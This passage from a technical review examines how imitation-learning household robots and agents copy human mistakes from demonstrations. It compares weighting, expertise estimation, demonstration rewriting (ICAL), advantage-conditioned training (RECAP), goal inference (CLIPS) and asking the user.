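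Other designs change what passes between the levels. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) trains its lower level to accept several kinds of steering command, so the upper level isn't limited to naming the next subtask. An earlier system, RT-H, describes movements in words such as "move arm forward", so a person can correct the movement itself as well as the choice of object, and the robot can learn from the correction. Gao and colleagues warn that language subgoals work only if the robot connects the words to the right things and checks whether it has done what they describe.

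Speed also affects how a robot handles interruptions. A large model may react too slowly if the person moves a cup while the robot is reaching for it. HiRT, another two-level system in Gao and colleagues' survey, runs its large model less often and lets a faster vision policy handle the movement. This raised success on tasks with changing scenes from 48 to 75 per cent, while success in static scenes stayed about the same. The improvement did not require better demonstrations, so a robot may react badly to a correction only because it is slow.

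Corrections can also hide faults from the final score. If one robot clears a table without help and another does so only after its user has stopped it from throwing away three clean plates, both have completed the task. Researchers looking for copied habits would therefore have to count corrections as well as successes.

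## Methods that aim at the intended task

The cloning loss treats useful actions and mistakes alike, so any method that separates them needs further information. For its playroom agent, DeepMind used millions of human judgements. Other methods use scores for a small part of the data, the identity of each demonstrator, a signal that a task failed, a model of how people plan, or answers from the user.

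### Weighting the demonstrations

One small change to the loss is to count some actions more than others:

$$\mathcal{L}_w(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[w(h_t,a_t)\,\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

Masking is the special case in which every weight $w$ is 0 or 1. The mixed endpoints in CVDN apply a similar idea, using a person's walk only if it passed through the planner's endpoint.

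*Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) derives the weight from a confidence score $r$, the probability that a recorded situation and action came from an optimal policy. If $\alpha$ is the share of optimal data, Bayes' rule gives a weight of $r/\alpha$, which makes the weighted recordings match the optimal ones. In the mug example, suppose a rater gives 0.9 to carrying the mug to the sink and 0.1 to putting it down. The average score is 0.7, so the weights are about 1.29 and 0.14, and the policy with the lowest loss puts the mug down 3.6 per cent of the time instead of 25 per cent. If the rater gave both actions the same score, the policy would not change.

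Wu and colleagues used this weight in adversarial imitation, which trains a discriminator alongside the agent, as DeepMind did. Their objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x,r}\left[\frac{r}{\alpha}\log\big(1-D(x)\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is a situation and an action, $p_\theta$ is the distribution the agent produces, and $D(x)$ is the estimated probability that $x$ came from the agent. The agent earns more reward when its behaviour resembles the highly weighted demonstrations. To avoid scoring everything by hand, one version of the method trains a classifier on the scored data and uses it to predict the remaining scores. Another version, IC-GAIL, mixes the agent's behaviour with the estimated bad part of the data and trains the agent until the mixture matches the whole dataset. Because the bad part is the same on both sides,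 the agent has to match the good part.

The team tested both versions on simulated bodies learning to move. The demonstrations came in equal amounts from an optimal policy and two partly trained ones, and a random 20 per cent of them had scores. IC-GAIL came close to optimal performance in four tasks but improved much less in a fifth. Adding random noise to the scores did little harm in the one task where the team tried it. However, the scores came from a classifier that was pretrained on the demonstrations and stood in for human raters. The agents also had to practise in the environment.

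Min and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that household dialogue datasets have no such scores. Creating them for TEACh would take a lot of work. Its 5,475 training instances contain about 20 actions each, so scoring a fifth of them would require roughly 22,000 judgements, and each rater would have to read the conversation.

*Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) learns the weights during training. An inner loss fits the policy to the weighted demonstrations, an outer loss evaluates the resulting policy, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the outer loss. The method still requires some independent measure of quality. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) warns that when poor demonstrations predominate, estimated confidence tends to shift towards them. A mistake that most Followers made could therefore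 receive a high weight.

### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, needed only a record of who made each demonstration. Their method, ILEED, assumes that person $i$ in situation $s$ follows a good policy $\pi_\theta$ with probability $\rho_i(s)$ and otherwise chooses at random from the set of actions $\mathcal{A}$:

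$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

The loss is the average of $-\log \pi_i(a \mid s)$ over the recorded actions. Training adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ and each person's expertise $\rho_i$ together, and at test time the agent uses only $\pi_\theta$. If one person keeps doing things that nobody else does, training can lower that person's expertise and leave the policy almost unchanged. If every $\rho_i$ is set to 1, the method becomes ordinary behaviour cloning.

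Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on a robomimic task in which a robot arm places a square nut on a rod. Six people of differing skill had supplied 50 demonstrations each. ILEED succeeded 66.4 per cent of the time on average across seven combinations of these demonstrations, compared with 61.6 per cent for a strong network trained by behaviour cloning. ILEED's success rate was 3.3 to 8.0 percentage points higher on the six smaller combinations, but both methods scored 78.0 per cent on the full set.

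In a simulated grid with moving obstacles, ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91 when only one of ten demonstrators was competent, while cloning earned 0.18. But ILEED also beat cloning by 0.94 to 0.63 when all ten were competent, so filtering out bad demonstrators can't account for the whole difference.

The assumption of random errors fits TEACh poorly. The Follower had 16 actions, so random choice would produce any particular wrong action at most one time in 16. If a quarter of people put the mug down at the same point, the model has to attribute most of those slips to the good policy. A Follower who competently tidies the kitchen when the Commander wants coffee doesn't look random either. Beliaev and colleagues suggest that future work should consider kinds of error other than noise.

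### Rewriting the demonstrations

ICAL repairs faulty demonstrations instead of giving them less weight. Sarch, Jang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *VLM Agents Generate Their Own Memories* and tested it on whole TEACh chores. They started with 250 human recordings, keeping the instructions and video but removing the record of the person's actions. A separate network, trained on 300 other sessions, predicted each action from consecutive images. The resulting demonstrations therefore contained both human mistakes and labelling mistakes.

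ICAL turns each recording into a short program and asks a large pretrained model to remove errors and unnecessary steps. The model also adds a summary, a plan, notes on how objects change, and comments explaining the reasoning. An agent then runs the program in the simulator. If a step fails or the chore is incomplete, the model receives feedback such as "The Toaster is full right now" and revises the actions and the notes. The paper calls this the human-in-the-loop phase, but in TEACh the feedback came from the simulator's record of progress. ICAL stored the 122 programs that eventually succeeded and discarded the rest.

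For a new chore, the system retrieves the five most similar stored examples and puts them in a language model's prompt. The table gives results in unseen rooms with GPT-3.5 as the planner and perfect information about objects.

| Examples in the prompt | Success | Goal conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 24.6% |
| Raw demonstrations, guessed actions | 17.2% | 26.6% |
| Raw demonstrations, true actions | 26.5% | 29.5% |
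| Examples written by experts for HELPER | 34.5% | 36.7% |
| ICAL | 35.1% | 49.3% |
| ICAL without the rewriting and annotation phase | 29.4% | 44.9% |
| ICAL without feedback from the simulator | 29.9% | 41.0% |

ICAL's examples came from the recordings with guessed actions, so the comparable baseline is 17.2 per cent. Using the true actions raised this to 26.5 per cent without correcting any human mistakes. Accurate action labels alone could therefore account for about half of ICAL's 17.9-point gain. The remaining 8.6 points could come from correcting human mistakes, from the annotations or from keeping only programs that worked.

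The ablations don't settle this question. Success fell by 5.7 points without the initial rewriting phase and by 5.2 points without feedback, but both steps affect the corrected actions as well as the notes. Isolating the effect of correction would require a test with the corrected actions and no notes.

The closest evidence comes from running the programs on their original chores, where only the actions matter. With true action labels, the raw demonstrations completed 100 of the 250 chores and the ICAL versions completed 142. With guessed actions, they completed 36 and 122. ICAL therefore corrects actions, and it has more to correct when the labels are bad. Human mistakes probably don't explain all 150 failures of the raw demonstrations with true actions, since TEACh kept only sessions in which people had succeeded. Turning a recording into a program and running it with different navigation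 software may have introduced other errors. The model also received feedback from the simulator about what was still missing, which a robot in a home wouldn't have.

When the team used GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 for the rewriting, the number of completed chores fell from 122 to 52. Sarch and colleagues warn that ICAL may be unable to handle extremely misleading demonstrations, which could include long stretches of misaligned intent.

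With perception from camera images, ICAL's success rate was 10.5 per cent, less than a third of its score with perfect information. Better examples can't help when the agent fails to recognise an object it needs. The paper's main results list the 10.5 per cent figure under unseen rooms, but an appendix lists it under seen rooms. The appendix is probably right, because it compares the figure with earlier systems' known scores in seen rooms. In the same test, HELPER's expert-written examples scored 8.3 per cent with ICAL's other components and 12.2 per cent with HELPER's own, which include hand-written checks and error correction.

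*E2CL*, by Wang, Leong and colleagues (2024), corrects the agent's mistakes. The agent, a language model, starts partway through an expert's plan in a simulated home and takes the next step. The simulator reports whether the step is possible, and the expert's next action becomes the correction. The model also explores without the expert, and GPT-4o suggests fixes that the team keeps only if the simulator can execute them. On 50 unfamiliar tasks, 57 per cent of the trained model's plans were executable, compared with 35 per cent for plain cloning. However, an executable plan isn't necessarily correct, and the method assumes that the expert was right. If an expert fiddled needlessly with a mug, training would teach the agent to do the same instead of taking a sensible action.

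### Labelling good actions and asking for them

A network can also learn from good and bad actions together if its input indicates which is which. In testing, researchers set the indicator to "good". Yan and colleagues' quality tags work this way, but each tag applies to a whole recording. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence labelled individual actions in $\pi^*_{0.6}$: *a VLA That Learns From Experience*.

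Their method, RECAP, starts from human demonstrations and adds the robot's own attempts, some with corrections by a human operator. Someone marks each attempt as a success or failure. A second network, the value function $V$, learns from these outcomes to predict how far the robot is from finishing. The advantage of an action compares what happened over the next $N$ steps with what the value function predicted:

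$$A(o_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N})\right] - V(o_t)$$

The mug example shows how this exposes a no-op. Suppose each step costs 1, ten steps remain if a person carries the mug straight to the sink, and a slip uses two steps and returns them to the same choice. A quarter of people slip each time, so the expected number of remaining steps $n$ satisfies

$$n = 0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times (2 + n)$$

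which gives about 10.7. Taking two steps towards the sink has an advantage of $-2 - 8 + 10.7$, or about 0.7. The slip has an advantage of $-2 - 10.7 + 10.7 = -2$. Nobody has to mark the slip as a mistake, because the value function shows that two steps produced no progress.

RECAP reduces the advantage to a yes-or-no indicator $I$ and trains the policy by supervised learning on all the data, with $I$ as an extra input. *ExToken* (2026), a later method for training vision-language-action models, describes the training as a balance between ordinary behaviour cloning and cloning with the indicator. Amin and colleagues contrast this with weighting methods, which discard or largely ignore much of the data. The improved policy is

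$$\hat\pi(a \mid o,\ell) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o,\ell)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I,o,\ell)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o,\ell)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $\ell$ is the instruction, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy that produced the data, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference for good actions. At $\beta = 1$, this is just the policy with the indicator switched on. Suppose an imperfect value function labels 90 per cent of the movements towards the sink as good, but also 20 per cent of the slips. The slip rate then falls from 25 to 6.9 per cent at $\beta = 1$, and to 1.6 per cent at $\beta = 2$.

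On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. The trained robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. Yan and colleagues' tags raised success on a physical robot by less than one percentage point. Grading individual actions may explain part of the difference, but RECAP also added new practice and human corrections. Physical Intelligence was testing its own system, and the main results don't measure how many faults copied from humans the training removed.

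RECAP should work better on wasted actions than on misaligned intent. If someone tidies the kitchen during a coffee task and the rater notices, the attempt counts as a failure and its actions get low values. If the rater doesn't notice, the attempt counts as a success, and the value function learns to treat tidying as progress towards making coffee.

### Inferring the goal and planning afresh

The previous methods all train a policy on recorded actions. Another approach treats those actions as evidence about what the person wants, then computes a new plan. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses both actions and language as evidence. Its system, CLIPS, models the person as someone who has a goal, plans how they and the assistant could reach it, and describes part of that plan aloud. A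 language model estimates how likely the person's words are under each possible plan.

In simplified form, the probability of a goal $g$ after an utterance $u$ and actions $a_1$ to $a_T$ is

$$P(g \mid u,a_{1:T}) \propto P(g)\,P(u \mid g)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{e^{-\beta Q_g(s_t,a_t)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta Q_g(s_t,a')}}$$

where $Q_g(s,a)$ is the expected cost of reaching the goal after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Here $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose the cheaper action. A person with a low $\beta$ makes many mistakes, but expensive mistakes are always rarer than cheap ones.

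Suppose the person wants either coffee or a salad, with equal probability. They ask for a clean mug, pick up a knife and put it down again. The request has a probability of 0.20 if they want coffee and 0.01 if they want a salad. At each step they have two options, the worse of which adds two steps, and $\beta$ is 1. The table shows how the evidence accumulates.

| What the person does | Probability if they want coffee | Probability if they want a salad | Coffee, given everything so far |
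|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a clean mug | 0.20 | 0.01 | 95% |
| Picks up a knife | 0.12 | 0.88 | 73% |
| Puts the knife down | 0.88 | 0.12 | 95% |

If the intended task is making coffee, the person's request follows directly from it, and picking up the knife was a mistake. Once the person puts the knife down, the two actions amount to a no-op, so the assistant infers the task from the request. It can then fetch a mug without touching the knife, whereas a cloned agent would have learned to pick up the knife some of the time.

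The inferred goal depends on $\beta$, which sets how error-prone people are in the model. With $\beta = 3$, someone making coffee is so unlikely to pick up the knife that the probability that coffee is the goal falls to 5 per cent, despite the request. CLIPS can treat $\beta$ as uncertain and estimate it along with the goal.

CLIPS leaves its own actions out of the evidence it uses to infer the person's goal. Otherwise, an assistant that had been standing still might infer that the goal required no help. Ortega and colleagues describe this kind of self-delusion and propose the remedy that CLIPS uses. CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the possible goals, so it can help before it is certain which goal the person has.

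Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on puzzles involving locked doors and on tasks in a simulated home. In one household task, the person puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives, and the assistant has to work out how many to bring. CLIPS inferred goals more accurately and gave more useful help than a system that followed instructions literally, one that inferred goals from actions alone, or GPT-4V. Its judgements also closely matched those of human raters.

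These tests were much more controlled than TEACh. CLIPS had a list of possible goals (6 to 12 in the simulated home) and evaluated every one. It also had a planner that could estimate the cost of each action. A TEACh agent would have to work out the state of the kitchen from camera images, and each of the twelve kinds of chore can involve many different objects and places.

### Telling a goal from an error

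*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) raises a more basic objection to inferring goals. It describes behaviour as the product of a reward, which is what a person wants, and a planner, which turns that reward into actions. Many pairs of reward and planner produce the same behaviour. A Follower who leaves the coffee machine on might want coffee and have forgotten to switch the machine off, or might want it left on and have made no mistake. They might even want the opposite of what their actions achieve and always choose the worst action for getting it. More recordings don't help, because all of these pairs predict the same recordings.

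Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't separate their preferences from their mistakes. The assumption that a person never errs and wants exactly what they do is about as simple as any other, and it turns every mistake into a preference. EDH scoring applies this assumption when it requires an agent to leave the coffee machine on because the human did.

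Beliaev and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in ILEED. Suppose there are only two actions, and people carry the mug to the sink 75 per cent of the time and put it down 25 per cent of the time. They could be experts following a policy that mixes the actions in those proportions. They could also have an expertise of 0.5 and a policy of always going to the sink, since half of their choices would then be random and half of those would be wrong. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, but only the second leads to an agent that always carries the mug to the sink.

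One approach is to make a carefully chosen assumption about human error. ILEED assumes that errors are random, which makes the good policy provably recoverable under certain conditions. These conditions are easier to meet with more demonstrators, because one explanation has to fit everyone's pattern of mistakes. CLIPS assumes that people are always more likely to choose actions that achieve their goal with less effort. This works for occasional mistakes, but not for a mistake that most people make. If 60 per cent of people leave the coffee machine on, CLIPS has to treat leaving it on as part of what they want.

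Another reply to the objection is that the Commander asked for coffee, even if the Follower's actions can't show whether they wanted it. Speech is also behaviour, so this reply assumes that people usually mean what they say, which most people would accept for a household chore. Restricting the possible goals helps too, because a list of chores won't include "pick up a knife and put it back". The objection therefore has less force for a robot choosing among familiar chores than for a system trying to learn everything a person values from their behaviour. It still applies to details that nobody mentions, such as whether to switch the coffee machine off.

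### Asking the user

An agent that remains unsure can ask. Whether it should depends on how disruptive the question would be and how much harm a wrong guess would do. In the knife example, the probability of coffee drops to 73 per cent while the person is holding the knife. If preparing for the wrong chore would waste ten steps, acting immediately wastes 2.7 steps on average. A question as disruptive as two wasted steps is therefore worth asking if the answer is reliable. After the person puts the knife down, the expected waste falls to about 0.5 steps, and the agent should just fetch the mug.

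DialFRED is a benchmark based on ALFRED in which agents can ask questions about their tasks. In its original results, which Sarch and colleagues report alongside their own for HELPER-X, an Episodic Transformer trained by behaviour cloning succeeded in 18.3 per cent of tasks in unseen rooms with instructions alone, and in 32.0 per cent when it received every available answer. Success reached 33.6 per cent when a separate network, trained by reinforcement learning, decided what to ask and when. Most of the gain came from having the answers, and choosing the questions added only 1.6 points.

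This result indicates that a cloned end-to-end network can use answers in some circumstances, although E.T. almost never benefited from them in TEACh. DialFRED's answers are easier to use than TEACh's because they have a fixed form and concern the object the agent needs next. ALFRED's demonstrations came from a planning program, so DialFRED's cloned agent probably also learned from cleaner recordings.

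HELPER-X, which asks when it can't find an object or has seen several of the same kind, gained much less from asking. Its best version reached 20.0 per cent, below the cloned agent's 33.6. But it used only seven examples from the benchmark, while the cloned agent had thousands of demonstrations and the questioning network had extensive practice.

Asking a real user is harder than asking a program that always answers correctly. The user may be in another room, give a vague reply or tire of the questions. The agent also has to recognise that it is uncertain. The robots that went to a familiar object when researchers had requested a different one could not have asked about the conflict without some sign of it.

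### The advice to avoid imitation

Min and colleagues wrote that "imitation learning should be avoided" as a first step, though they allowed that future work might overcome the problems they found. Taken literally, this would rule out most of the methods that have since made progress. RECAP still trains its policy on recorded actions, and even Symbiote learns its subgoals from demonstrations. Min and colleagues say only that Symbiote does not imitate low-level actions.

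Even faulty demonstrations can be useful. In the ICAL experiment, raw human demonstrations with true action labels more than doubled GPT-3.5's success rate. Training the model by supervised imitation on 99 demonstrations that ICAL had corrected and annotated, with no examples in the prompt, raised success from 11.8 to 23.2 per cent. In DialFRED, the cloned agent outperformed HELPER-X, another case in which learning from many demonstrations gave better results than prompting with a few.

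The advice is better supported as a warning against cloning every low-level action without information about which ones served the task. In TEACh, E.T. was trained that way and completed far fewer whole chores than HELPER-X, which used a handful of examples and a much stronger language model. CLIPS shows that an assistant can work without imitation when it has a short list of goals and a good planner, but nobody has shown this for conversations as untidy as TEACh's.

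A more direct test of the advice would be to train the same language model on raw and rewritten versions of the same 99 demonstrations. The ICAL paper reports results only for the rewritten version. If the model did nearly as well with the raw version, the faults in the recordings would be a minor problem for a large pretrained model. If it did much worse, developers would have good reason to repair demonstrations before collecting more.
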